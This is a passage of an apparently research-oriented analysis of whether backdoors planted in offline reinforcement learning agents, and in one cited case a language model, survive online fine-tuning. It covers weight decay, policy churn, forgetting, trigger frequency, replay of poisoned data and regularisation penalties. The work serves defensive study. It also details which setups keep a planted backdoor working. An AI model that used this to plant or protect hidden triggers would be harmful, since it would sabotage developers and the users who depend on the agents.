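When the clean values are 14 and 3, the backdoor no longer works, even though the agent has never encountered the trigger and the trigger weight is still 8. With the trigger present, the agent chooses the planted action as long as the gap between the two clean values is smaller than 8. That gap was 6 before fine-tuning, and it is 11 in the run that erases the backdoor and 6 in the run that doesn't. Raising both values equally therefore doesn't help. Online learning erases the backdoor only if it makes the difference between good and bad actions larger than the offline agent estimated.

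The gap needed to erase the backdoor depends partly on the attacker. With a trigger weight of 12 instead of 8, the planted action would still win at 14 and 3, a gap of 11. In the attack of Gong and colleagues, the attacker chooses the false rewards, and higher ones should leave a wider margin. The erased backdoor is also only dormant. With the original weight of 8, the planted action would win again if the environment later changed and the gap shrank below 8.

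### Weight decay

Weight decay can shrink even the trigger weight, which clean data leaves alone. In its decoupled form, the optimiser multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, separately from the gradient update, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. A weight that gets no gradient from the data then shrinks after $T$ steps to the fraction

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

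Whether weight decay disables the backdoor can depend on the decay coefficient, so two developers could both report using weight decay and get opposite results. Over 250,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, a coefficient of 0.01 gives an exponent of −0.75, so about 47% of the trigger weight remains and it shrinks from 8 to 3.8. If clean data holds the constants near 10 and 4, the bad action is then worth only 7.8 under the trigger, less than the good action's 10. The backdoor fails once the trigger weight drops below 6, after about 96,000 steps. With a coefficient of 0.0001, about 99% of the weight remains after the full run, and the backdoor would take 9.6 million steps to fail.

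The older way of applying weight decay can shrink a frozen weight much faster. It adds the penalty $\lambda w$ to the gradient before the optimiser processes it. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. The penalty is the trigger weight's only gradient, so every step is close to the full learning rate, almost regardless of $\lambda$. The weight would fall from 8 to 6 in under 7,000 steps. The effect should be far weaker for most weights in a deep network, because they also receive noisy gradients from the data that are much larger than a small penalty. It would be strongest for triggers like the unused byte in Boxing, for which the proof of survival is otherwise cleanest.

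Weight decay also removes a backdoor in a useful direction. As the trigger's contribution shrinks, what remains is the agent's ordinary behaviour.

### How far a single update spreads

In a real network, a single clean update can change behaviour in more states than practitioners expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 15 Atari games and compared each Q-network with a copy of itself from one update earlier. The highest-valued action had changed in about 10% of states, although the update used only 32 transitions. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

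This churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where play was arguably already optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Schaul and colleagues then varied one part of the training setup at a time. Holding the data distribution or the training targets constant made little difference, but replacing deep learning with a linear function of fixed features reduced churn sharply. They attribute churn to noisy updates, each of which can change the network's output in every state.

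This is strong evidence against assuming that a deep network's behaviour stays fixed in unvisited states, but weaker evidence that a backdoor disappears. Schaul and colleagues measured churn on states from the replay buffer, and a triggered state may differ from those in several ways.

The preferred action changes most easily when two actions have nearly equal values. Schaul and colleagues found that it changed much less often under an algorithm that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. An attacker who gives the planted action a high reward also widens that gap, so the agent should switch away from the planted action less often than from a typical preferred action.

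Much of the churn also has no lasting effect. An agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state, on average, and still plays well. If one update switches the planted action off and another soon switches it back on, the backdoor is still there.

On the other hand, later batches revisit the states in the replay buffer and correct the damage there, but no batch corrects the response to the trigger, so small changes in that response could add up. Tang and Berseth describe how this might happen in an agent with separate value and policy networks. A change in the Q-values outside the batch alters the direction the policy moves, the change in the policy alters the Q-value targets, and the errors accumulate.

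### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

Churn concerns single updates. The best evidence on whole fine-tuning runs comes from *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which studied agents pre-trained to perform well in states beyond those they meet early in fine-tuning. Until the agent reaches those states, they contribute nothing to its updates, just like triggered states.

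One test used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The network was pre-trained by behavioural cloning on 115 billion transitions from a rule-based bot's games. It scored 5,218 points but rarely left the first level, so it had little experience of deeper levels when online fine-tuning began. Wołczyk and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with three ways of preventing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the pre-trained behaviour. Continued cloning keeps training the network to imitate the bot on stored games. Kickstarting penalises departures from the pre-trained policy in the states the agent visits online.

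| Agent | NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained online from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| With continued cloning | 7,610 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed most of the network's abilities and left it slightly worse than one with no pre-training. The fine-tuned agent hardly ever left the first level, so the total score cannot show where the ability was lost. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore saved 200 games as the bot entered level 4, and another 200 at a later puzzle level, and let the agents play on from there. Performance in these deeper parts fell quickly once plain fine-tuning began.

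The comparison is flawed because Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off the bonus for random actions in the runs with a method against forgetting, so part of the difference may come from that. Weight decay probably explains little. They list a coefficient of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and in the decoupled form a million updates at those values would shrink a weight by only 1%.

Their test on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player crosses a series of rooms, is closer to a before-and-after test of a backdoor. They pre-trained an agent only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it from the first room. The agent took about 20 million steps to get back to Room 7. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly placed copies of it in that room to see whether it could still collect something there or leave by a new exit. Its success rate fell considerably while it was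 getting no experience of the room, and only partly recovered after it returned. With continued cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed close to the pre-trained agent's.

The robot experiments used soft actor-critic, the online algorithm in the offline-to-online recipe described earlier. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and then push another object around a wall. Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained it on the last two tasks until it always succeeded, then fine-tuned it on the whole sequence. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final task was zero.

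Each task in this network had its own output layer. While the arm practised the early tasks, the output layers for the later ones received no gradient, so the damage must have come through the layers that all tasks share. Kumar and colleagues blamed the output layer in their image networks, so a trigger response could perhaps fail in either the shared layers or the output layer.

Distance from the training data did not protect the skill either. In another run, the arm first had to do its two known tasks with every observation shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the original tasks, a shift of 0.1 caused some, and shifts of 1 and 10 caused total forgetting. If interference depended only on how similar the inputs were, the largest shift should have caused the least forgetting. A trigger far outside clean experience may therefore be less safe from interference than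 the linear models in the case for survival suggest.

### Why a backdoor may last longer than a skill

A skill and a backdoor differ in what the network needs in order to store them. Wołczyk and colleagues have a small example that makes this visible. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its probability of going right is

$$\sigma(w\cdot o + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the observation $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. They pre-trained the agent on the way back only, so it had learned to go left. If it had learned this mainly through the constant $b$, which acts in both directions, then learning to go right on the way out overwrote it. If it had learned it mainly through $w$, which tells the two directions apart, there was little interference.

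A backdoor has to rely on something like $w$, because the agent must act well without the trigger and badly with it, and a constant that applies equally to both cases cannot produce that difference. Ordinary skills don't have to change with the trigger, so they may depend more on shared weights and fade sooner. The constants still matter, as the run that ended at 14 and 3 showed, but they erase the backdoor only by outweighing the trigger's contribution.

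A skill is also easier to ruin than a backdoor. Pushing an object around a wall takes a long series of good actions, and a few bad ones are enough to fail. In the robot experiment, the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions when its success rate had already reached zero. Sabotage is far less demanding, so a hopping robot that has partly forgotten the planted action may still fall over when the trigger appears.

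Forgetting also depends on how new the task is. The arm had to learn two new tasks, which produced large errors and large weight updates, whereas an offline-to-online agent usually continues with the task it already knows. When Wołczyk and colleagues put the familiar tasks first in the sequence, the arm practised them from the start and did not forget them. A backdoored agent never practises its trigger response, but its weights may change much less than the arm's did.

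### Forgetting is not the same as repair

Interference comes from updates made for other states, so it does not inherently favour the right action when the trigger appears. It may weaken the planted response without replacing it with a good one. For example, some Atari agents choose among 18 actions. If fine-tuning left such an agent choosing at random whenever the trigger appeared, it would take the planted action about 6% of the time. An experimenter who measured only the attack success rate would report that the backdoor had almost gone, but the agent would take any particular correct action just as rarely, and the trigger would still ruin its play.

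The image results leave the same doubt. Sha and colleagues obtained an attack success rate of 8.2% on a dataset with ten classes, where a network that guessed on triggered images would score about 10%, so the low rate doesn't show that the network classifies those images correctly. Its accuracy on triggered images would settle the question. For an agent, the corresponding measure is the performance drop.

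This objection is weakened by the fact that triggered inputs usually resemble clean ones. In the robot attacks of Gong and colleagues, the trigger leaves most of the observation unchanged, so the network's response still depends partly on the robot's actual position, and online training keeps improving that part of the response. If the trigger's own effect fades at the same time, the response moves towards what the agent would do without the trigger, which is usually right. Repair is likely when the trigger's effect is simply added to otherwise normal behaviour, but less likely when the trigger produces a pattern of internal activity that never occurs in clean states, because little of the good behaviour learned in those states would then carry over.

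### When developers try to prevent forgetting

Wołczyk and colleagues recommend that developers routinely use methods against forgetting when they fine-tune pre-trained agents. These methods can protect a backdoor as well as a skill, but how much they protect it depends on the method and the data. Continued training on stored offline examples would directly retrain the planted response if any of the examples contained the trigger. Elastic weight consolidation uses a set of examples to estimate which weights matter, so it gives little protection to weights that matter only for the trigger if those examples are all clean.

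Fine-tuning on examples without the trigger can weaken a backdoor, at least in language models. Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor designed to outlast fine-tuning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Further supervised training on programming and mathematics reduced the attack success rate to 67%. The rate stayed at 100% when they mixed clean film reviews into that training to preserve the original skill. It also stayed at 100% when they froze some of the parameters instead, but the model's accuracy on programming problems was then only 9.8%, against 45.8% with ordinary updates.

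This protection did not extend to ordinary backdoors. Cui and colleagues tested a backdoor with a plain trigger of rare words in the same two rounds of fine-tuning, first on clean film reviews and then on the new subjects with film reviews mixed in. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% and then to 10% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 87% to 4% and then to 2% in a model with one billion parameters from another family. Preserving the clean skill therefore preserved only the backdoor that its designers had built to last.

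## Does online experience ever contain the trigger?

Interference matters most when the agent never encounters the trigger online. If the trigger does appear, the agent can learn directly from its mistake. The argument that backdoors survive fine-tuning depends on the trigger almost never appearing online. Some triggers cannot appear there, but others are things that a robot, another driver or an opponent might normally do.

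### Triggers that no action can produce

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD*, a defence for backdoored agents, state the usual assumption about overlay triggers: the attacker changes what the agent perceives, while the next state still depends on the real state and the agent's action. The observation at step $t$ is then

$$o_t = s_t + m_t\,\delta$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if someone inserts the trigger $\delta$ at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions influence $s_t$ but not $m_t$. If the attacker stays away during fine-tuning, $m_t$ is 0 at every step under every policy, so the share of triggered states is exactly zero.

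Exploration bonuses therefore don't help, because rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar states changes which real states it visits but leaves $m_t$ at 0.

The argument requires that no real state look like a triggered one. The unused byte in Boxing meets this condition, but the driving trigger of Gong and colleagues may not quite meet it. That trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner of a 48-by-48 image, and bright sky or a pale building could fill those pixels and many around them. Gong and colleagues did not test whether such a scene sets off the backdoor.

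### Triggers that can arise in the environment

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) introduced backdoors whose triggers fall within the environment's own range of observations, along with a simple method for training them into an agent. Such triggers are reachable but can still be rare, as with the missing Breakout tile.

An exploration bonus can help if the agent's own actions lead to the trigger, but it helps much less if someone else has to act. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) use the path taken by one or more other vehicles as the trigger. They specify these paths in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order and timing of events. A condition could be, for example, that one car overtakes and another brakes within two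 seconds. They tested the attack on five driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, with six combinations of trigger and planted action.

Ordinary traffic could produce such a manoeuvre by chance. But the attackers also train the agent not to react to paths that merely resemble the trigger. The better this training works, the more closely a path must match the trigger to activate the backdoor, and the less often that will happen by accident.

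In two-player games the trigger can be a sequence of the opponent's moves, as in BACKDOORL. An opponent with a fixed policy may never make those moves, but one that is also learning has an incentive to, because it gains when the agent fails. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained opponents to reduce the reward of a frozen backdoored agent. Within 2,000 training iterations, the opponents found moves that set off the backdoor in at least 11.6% of randomised environments for four-legged "ant" robots and 36.6% for humanoids. They found no such moves against clean agents.

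These opponents had some help, because the game ran for another 50 steps after their last move to give the harm time to show, and they earned a large reward if it did. A developer who fine-tunes an agent against a learning opponent might still run into this kind of trigger without looking for it.

### How many encounters to expect

Suppose fine-tuning lasts 250,000 steps and each step has the same small, independent chance $q$ of containing the trigger. The chance of at least one encounter is

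$$1-(1-q)^{250{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-250{,}000\,q}$$

| Frequency of the trigger | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one | Expected replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 64 |
| 1 step in 100,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 640 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 25 | Almost 100% | 6,400 |

The last column assumes one update per step, with batches of 256 drawn evenly from a buffer that holds only online experience. The algorithm then draws 64 million transitions over the run, and the trigger's share of them is the same as its share of the steps. (Leftover offline data would lower the share of these new, truthful transitions.)

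An encounter is replayed 256 times on average, but earlier encounters are replayed more. A transition that enters the buffer at step $t$ is replayed about $256\ln(250{,}000/t)$ times by the end, which is 589 times for an encounter at step 25,000 and 27 times for one at step 225,000.

### Three ordinary readings

Gong and colleagues' robot triggers are hard to place in this table. Each trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. Each value is ordinary on its own, so whether online experience contains the trigger depends on how often all three occur together.

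Three continuous readings will practically never match the trigger exactly, so whether online experience contains it depends on how close a match has to be. If a reading matches when it falls within the middle 10% of its recorded values, and the three readings vary independently, all three match on one step in 1,000, or about 250 times during fine-tuning. If only the middle 1% counts, they match on one step in a million.

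The three velocity readings surely don't vary independently. A running robot repeats the same movements with every stride, so its velocities trace a loop. If the loop passes close to the trigger, a match occurs on almost every stride; otherwise, matches come only from stumbles and exploratory actions.

The robots' normal performance suggests a rough upper limit on how often the trigger occurs by chance. In Half-Cheetah, showing the trigger on one step in 50 cut the poisoned agents' return by 12.9% on average, but poisoning reduced return by only 0.3% when the trigger was not shown. If chance matches do the same damage per step, they can't occur on more than about one step in 2,000. Fine-tuning could therefore include up to about 120 matches, or none. This is an inference, because Gong and colleagues did not count how often the combination arises, though anyone could count it in the public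 datasets they used.

### How near a visited state has to be

A visit to a state near the trigger helps only if the agent's estimate in that state is wrong and correcting it also changes the estimate in the triggered state. These conditions correspond to the two factors in Tang and Berseth's formula, the remaining error and the overlap in weights.

The first condition may often fail. Nine-tenths of the poisoned dataset is clean, and where the clean data includes states near the trigger, offline training has already taught the agent to act normally in them. There would be little to correct when the agent visits those states later. The driving attack uses look-alike paths to produce the same effect deliberately.

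However, backdoors can still activate when an observation doesn't exactly match the trigger. When Gong and colleagues added sensor noise to triggered observations, the average performance drop hardly changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%. *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, 2022), an earlier version of *PolicyCleanse*, reports that normal moves similar to the trigger moves can also make a backdoored agent perform badly. Some agents in a sumo-wrestling game were so sensitive that an untrained opponent's moves could set off the backdoor.

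The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Chen, Guo and colleagues retrained backdoored agents with an approximate copy of the trigger in the environment. The agents learned to cope with the copy but often remained vulnerable to the real trigger. In a team combat game, the win rate with the real trigger rose only from 1.3% to 6.7%. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one humanoid tries to stop another from crossing a line, it rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Before retraining, the win rate in that game was 52.8% when no trigger was present.

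Also resetting the neurons that responded most strongly to the copy gave much better results, 90.7% and 46.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include this step, so an accidental near match could set off the backdoor and make the agent fail without teaching it much about the real trigger.

### What an encounter teaches the agent

When the agent encounters the real trigger, it takes the overvalued planted action. The true reward $r$ makes the training target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ lower than the estimate, so each update lowers the planted action's value until another action has a higher value. This happens even if the developer doesn't know that the backdoor exists.

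The number of encounters this takes depends partly on the optimiser. The loss is averaged over the 256 transitions in a batch, so 256 replays of one transition have about the same effect as one update on that transition alone. Under plain gradient descent, the 6,400 replays in the table therefore amount to about 25 such updates. In the linear example from the case for survival, 15 updates were enough at a learning rate of 0.01, but it would take about 480 at 0.0003.

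Adam's rescaling of gradients largely cancels this dilution for a weight that only triggered transitions affect. With one triggered step in 10,000, such a weight could fall from 8 to 6 in roughly 40,000 steps at the lower learning rate. The rescaling would offset much less of the dilution for weights that clean states also affect.

A single encounter will often be too few also because it shows the agent the trigger in only one situation. The poisoned Half-Cheetah dataset contains about 100,000 fake transitions, which pair the trigger with many positions of the robot's body. Correcting the response in one position may not correct it in the others. The effect of an encounter also depends on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common online method, makes a few passes over each batch of experience and then discards it, so it does not replay an encounter hundreds of times.

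The correction is also weaker when the harm comes late. Guo and colleagues found that the reward of a backdoored agent fell clearly below normal only after about 40 steps. PPO judges an action partly by whether later rewards and states turn out better or worse than predicted. In its usual form, it weights a prediction error $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With the values Guo and colleagues used, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight at 40 steps is only about 0.1. The agent has to learn the rest indirectly, as its value estimates for the steps in between become more accurate.

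Q-learning has a similar problem when the trigger stays in view for several steps. The next state $s'$ is then also triggered, so the target includes another inflated value. The correction has to start at the last triggered step, where the next state is clean, and work backwards, so a 20-step burst needs 20 corrections in sequence.

### Retraining with the trigger present

Experiments in which the trigger appears throughout retraining serve as a positive control, testing whether online training can remove a backdoor at all. The most useful are in *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024). These agents were backdoored directly during their original training, without an offline dataset. *SHINE* then retrained them in an environment that showed the trigger with a fixed probability at each step.

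They compared plain PPO with their own method, which also penalises changes to the agent's behaviour in clean states and so requires knowing what the trigger looks like. The table gives the performance drop, calculated from their raw scores and win rates. QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training teams of agents.

| Task | Drop before retraining | After plain PPO | After SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
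| Pong | 101% | 89% | 1% |
| Space Invaders | 84% | 12% | 0% |
| Team combat, QMIX | 80% | 17% | 0% |
| Team combat, COMA | 36% | 8% | 5% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 64% | 28% | 3% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 65% | 0% | 3% |
| Run-to-Goal, ants | 69% | 26% | 1% |

Breakout is missing because there was no measurable backdoor effect to remove. The trigger lowered the backdoored agent's score by 27% and a clean agent's by 29%.

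Plain PPO reduced the drop in all seven tasks, but not always by repairing the response to the trigger. It did repair the response in Space Invaders, where the score with the trigger rose from 108 to 639, close to the original score of 685 without it. In Pong, the score with the trigger rose only from −0.010 to 0.032, while the score without it fell from 0.680 to 0.286. The drop of zero in Sumo also overstates the repair, because the win rate without the trigger fell from 29.3% to 23.5%. The SHINE results show that further training can nearly eliminate the drop while preserving performance without the trigger, at least when the developer can tell clean states from triggered ones.

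In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for plain retraining. In Breakout, the score with the trigger rose from 33 to 309, compared with an original score of 445 without the trigger. In Pong, the score with the trigger rose only from 2.1 to 3.0. This is weak confirmation because they describe the retraining as "under the same environment and training budget", which doesn't make clear whether the trigger appeared during it. Also, one of their team results, a win rate of 82.6%, is identical to that of Yuan and colleagues.

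Fine-tuning without the trigger gave a very different result. When Chen, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents in a clean environment, the Space Invaders score under the trigger went from 19 to 21. These agents were different from those in *SHINE*, but the game and the basic attack were the same.

The positive control used far more triggered experience than an agent is likely to get by accident. The lowest trigger probability Yuan and colleagues tried was 10% per step, which over 250,000 steps would mean 25,000 triggered steps, a thousand times as many as in the last row of the encounter table.

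*PolicyCleanse* succeeded with a smaller share of trigger samples. Guo and colleagues took recorded games in which the backdoor had been activated, used reinforcement learning to find better actions for them, and trained the agent to imitate the corrected games along with normal ones. This gave win rates at least 3% higher than those of BACKDOORL's own fine-tuning defence. In the humanoid games, 1,500 trigger samples alongside 100,000 normal games were enough for the best result. But this agent had corrected actions to copy, whereas an agent that encounters the trigger 25 times by chance has to discover the right response by itself.

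## Does the poisoned data stay in the training mix?

The encounter counts above are based on a replay buffer that holds only online experience, but many offline-to-online algorithms keep training on the offline dataset while the agent acts. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that most of these algorithms need the offline data for stability and performance. If that dataset is poisoned, the agent keeps learning the planted action during online training, even if it never encounters the trigger online.

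### How much old data each algorithm keeps

Yu and colleagues use the simplest design, a shared buffer that starts out holding the offline dataset. According to Zhou and colleagues, implicit Q-learning (IQL), another common offline algorithm, typically fills the buffer the same way. Li and colleagues list AWAC, an early offline-to-online method, among those that replay the offline data during fine-tuning.

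Other algorithms keep offline and online data in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from the offline one. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) modifies conservative Q-learning so that its value estimates start the online stage on a realistic scale. Offline data makes up half of every batch in three of its four groups of tasks and a quarter in the fourth, a simulated kitchen. *ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mixing the current mainstream. It also mentions QT-Opt, which gradually raises the online share from 1% to 50%, so at least half of each batch is always offline data.

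Developers can use the same algorithm but handle the offline data differently. Nakamoto and colleagues ran IQL with fixed offline shares of between 20% and 50%, and their own method has a setting that joins the offline and online buffers into one. Whether poisoned data is still in the mix therefore has to be checked in the configuration of the particular run.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), which also fills half of each batch from the offline dataset but trains the agent online from random weights, with no offline stage. The agent therefore starts without a backdoor, but a poisoned dataset could plant one during online training. RLPD uses layer normalisation, which limits how far Q-values can grow for actions outside the dataset. This should offer little protection against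 a backdoor, because the planted action is in the dataset. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an offline stage of a million updates to RLPD and still draws half of each batch from the offline dataset, so a backdoor could come through both the weights and the buffer.

### Counting the repetitions

Suppose 10% of the offline data is poisoned, as in the experiments of Gong and colleagues, and each batch has 256 transitions, of which half, or 128, come from the offline data. About 13 transitions in each batch are then poisoned, and over 250,000 updates the network trains on 3.2 million poisoned samples. The chance that a batch contains none is $0.9^{128}$, or about one in 700,000, so the whole run would probably not include a clean batch.

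A shared buffer dilutes the poison as the agent collects experience. If the dataset has $N$ transitions, $P$ of them poisoned, then after $t$ online steps a batch contains on average

$$256\cdot\frac{P}{N+t}$$

poisoned transitions. With one update per step, the total over $T$ steps is about

$$256\,P\,\ln\left(1+\frac{T}{N}\right)$$

How quickly the poisoned data is diluted depends on the size of the dataset. The table uses sizes of one million transitions (the size of the Half-Cheetah dataset), 100,000, and 17,000 (the size of a dataset Zhou and colleagues collected on a real robot arm).

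| Design | Poisoned per batch at the start | After 250,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared buffer, 1,000,000 offline transitions | 25.6 | 20.5 | 5.7 million |
| Shared buffer, 100,000 offline transitions | 25.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 million |
| Shared buffer, 17,000 offline transitions | 25.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 million |
| Half offline, half online | 12.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 million |
| One quarter offline | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 million |
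| Offline data discarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the largest dataset, the shared buffer replays the poison more often than half-and-half mixing does, even though new transitions dilute it. The shared buffer's batches contain less poison than half-and-half batches only once the agent has collected as many transitions as the dataset held, which takes a million steps here. For algorithms that make several updates per step, all of these replay totals are multiplied by the number of updates per step.

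This repetition would outweigh most accidental encounters with the trigger. If one online step in 10,000 contains the trigger, half-and-half mixing replays the true transitions from those steps about 3,200 times in total, and the false ones 3.2 million times. In the linear example from the case for survival, the false transitions give the bad action a value of 12 under the trigger, and the true ones give it 4. The best-fitting estimate is their weighted average, 11.99, which is still well above the good action's 10. It would fall below 10 only if about one online step in 30 contained the trigger.

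Repetition also counteracts weight decay, which disabled the backdoor in the same example at a coefficient of $\lambda = 0.01$. If a share $p$ of each batch is poisoned, those transitions pull the trigger weight $w$ back up, and it settles where the two forces balance:

$$\lambda w = 2p\,(12 - b - w)$$

With half-and-half mixing, $p$ is 0.05. If clean data holds the constant $b$ at 4, the weight settles at about 7.3. The backdoor needs a weight of only 6, so it keeps working however long training lasts.

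Rehearsal doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives, though. If online learning raised the good action's value to 14, the agent would prefer it under the trigger even with the bad action held at 12. This may be less likely in a task with many steps, because the bad action's training target also includes the estimated value of the next state, which tends to rise as the agent improves.

### Replay that favours familiar data

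Some algorithms choose which offline transitions to replay. Balanced replay, as Yang and colleagues describe it, favours those that resemble the current policy's own experience. It estimates how common a state and action are online compared with the offline data. That ratio is the product of two others:

$$\frac{d_{\text{on}}(s)}{d_{\text{off}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(a\mid s)}$$

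Here $d_{\text{on}}$ and $d_{\text{off}}$ are the frequencies of the state in the online and offline data, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that produced the offline actions. For an overlay trigger, $d_{\text{on}}(s)$ is zero, so the exact weight of every poisoned transition would be zero, which would remove it from training.

However, an algorithm can only estimate the ratio. Gong and colleagues' robot trigger sets three readings to ordinary values, so an estimator could easily treat a triggered observation as familiar. The estimate would then depend mostly on the second factor, which offers no protection because a backdoored policy responds to the trigger with the same planted action that the poisoned data records. The transition therefore looks like the agent's own behaviour.

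*Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* replaces the trained estimator with a simpler measure called "on-policyness". Any measure based only on how likely the current policy is to take the recorded action would favour poisoned transitions as long as the backdoor works. Yang and colleagues mention another method, A3RL, which also favours actions with a high estimated advantage. The false rewards are meant to raise that estimate for the poisoned actions.

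Yang and colleagues adjust the offline share during training, using a running estimate of which share helps the policy most. This changes how often the poison appears but doesn't separate it from clean data. At an offline share $m$, a batch of 256 still has about $25.6m$ poisoned transitions. Their method also treats the offline data as an anchor, on the assumption that plentiful samples leave little uncertainty about the relative value of actions. But 100,000 consistent fake transitions can make a false value look certain.

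### Discarding the dataset

Zhou and colleagues' warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) doesn't use the offline dataset during online fine-tuning. The pretrained policy first acts for 5,000 steps without being updated, and these transitions start a new replay buffer. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy and an ensemble of ten Q-networks, making four updates per step. If the trigger never appears during the online phase, no batch contains poisoned data, and any backdoor that remains comes from the pretrained weights.

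Fine-tuning can be brief under this method. A real robot arm's success rate at inserting a peg rose from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. The policy learned for only about 3,000 steps, which leaves little time for interference to erase anything.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the Q-function still fitted the offline data when they fine-tuned Cal-QL agents on a kitchen task with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% offline data in each batch. The less offline data they kept, the more the error on it grew, while the error on online data stayed small. This supports the case that fine-tuning erases the backdoor, since triggered states in a poisoned dataset would be part of the data that the network stops fitting.

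The warm-up partly reverses that effect. In a maze task, it kept the Q-values and errors on the discarded data stable. Zhou and colleagues also compared the policy before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that the policy kept its behaviour in relevant states but lost some potentially irrelevant behaviour. A response to a trigger that never appears is irrelevant in this sense, so it might be lost too. But their datasets were clean and they measured averages, so their results can't show what happens to a small group of triggered states.

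### Penalties that hold the policy in place

Some developers also add a penalty for changing the policy too much. A common form compares the current policy $\pi$ with the pretrained one, $\pi_0$:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's effect on a backdoor depends on the states in $B$. If they all come from clean online experience, as with the kickstarting method in the NetHack experiment, the penalty doesn't directly preserve the triggered response. It may still do so indirectly, because smaller changes in clean behaviour probably mean smaller changes to the weights that clean and triggered behaviour share.

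If $B$ includes poisoned offline states, the penalty trains the network to reproduce the pretrained policy's action in those states, which is the planted one. Correcting the false rewards in the dataset wouldn't prevent this, since the penalty doesn't use rewards. The developer would have to remove the triggered observations as well.

The penalty in conservative Q-learning acts on values. In the form that Nakamoto and colleagues give, it adds this term to the loss:

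$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim B}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

Minimising the penalty lowers the values of the actions the policy would take and raises those of the recorded actions. In a poisoned transition, the recorded action is the planted one, so while the backdoor works, the policy takes that same action and the two effects roughly cancel. If the policy starts to prefer a better action under the trigger, the penalty lowers its value and raises that of the planted action, which pushes the agent back towards the backdoor.

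Without offline data in the batch, the same penalty acts only on states the agent has visited. Li and colleagues describe it as an implicit anchor to the region that the pretrained policy visits. An overlay trigger lies outside that region. They expect the strongest resistance to change when a developer combines offline regularisation with replay of the offline data. If the dataset is poisoned, this combination would also protect the backdoor most.

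Policy expansion (PEX), which Yang and colleagues mention, goes further by using separate policies for offline and online learning. If the offline policy stays frozen and available, its backdoor remains intact. Whether the agent acts on it depends on how the algorithm chooses between the two policies, and a choice based on poisoned Q-values would favour the planted action.

### Why developers keep the data

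Discarding the dataset is an easy precaution, but it can reduce performance. Zhou and colleagues found that their method, WSRL, which discards the dataset, usually matched or beat algorithms that kept it. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, Nakamoto and colleagues found that performance improved more slowly when offline data made up a larger share of the training mix. But in a task where a robot hand moves an object, Li and colleagues found that RLPD, which trains on the offline data, beat WSRL by a wide margin.

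They explain such reversals by comparing the pretrained policy's return before fine-tuning with the average return in the dataset. Their rule is that a developer should preserve the policy or the dataset, whichever has the higher return. They tested this rule in 63 settings, using three pretraining algorithms on each of 21 combinations of task and dataset. In each setting, they compared the better of two methods that preserve the policy with the better of two that replay the data.

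| Before fine-tuning | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Replaying the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
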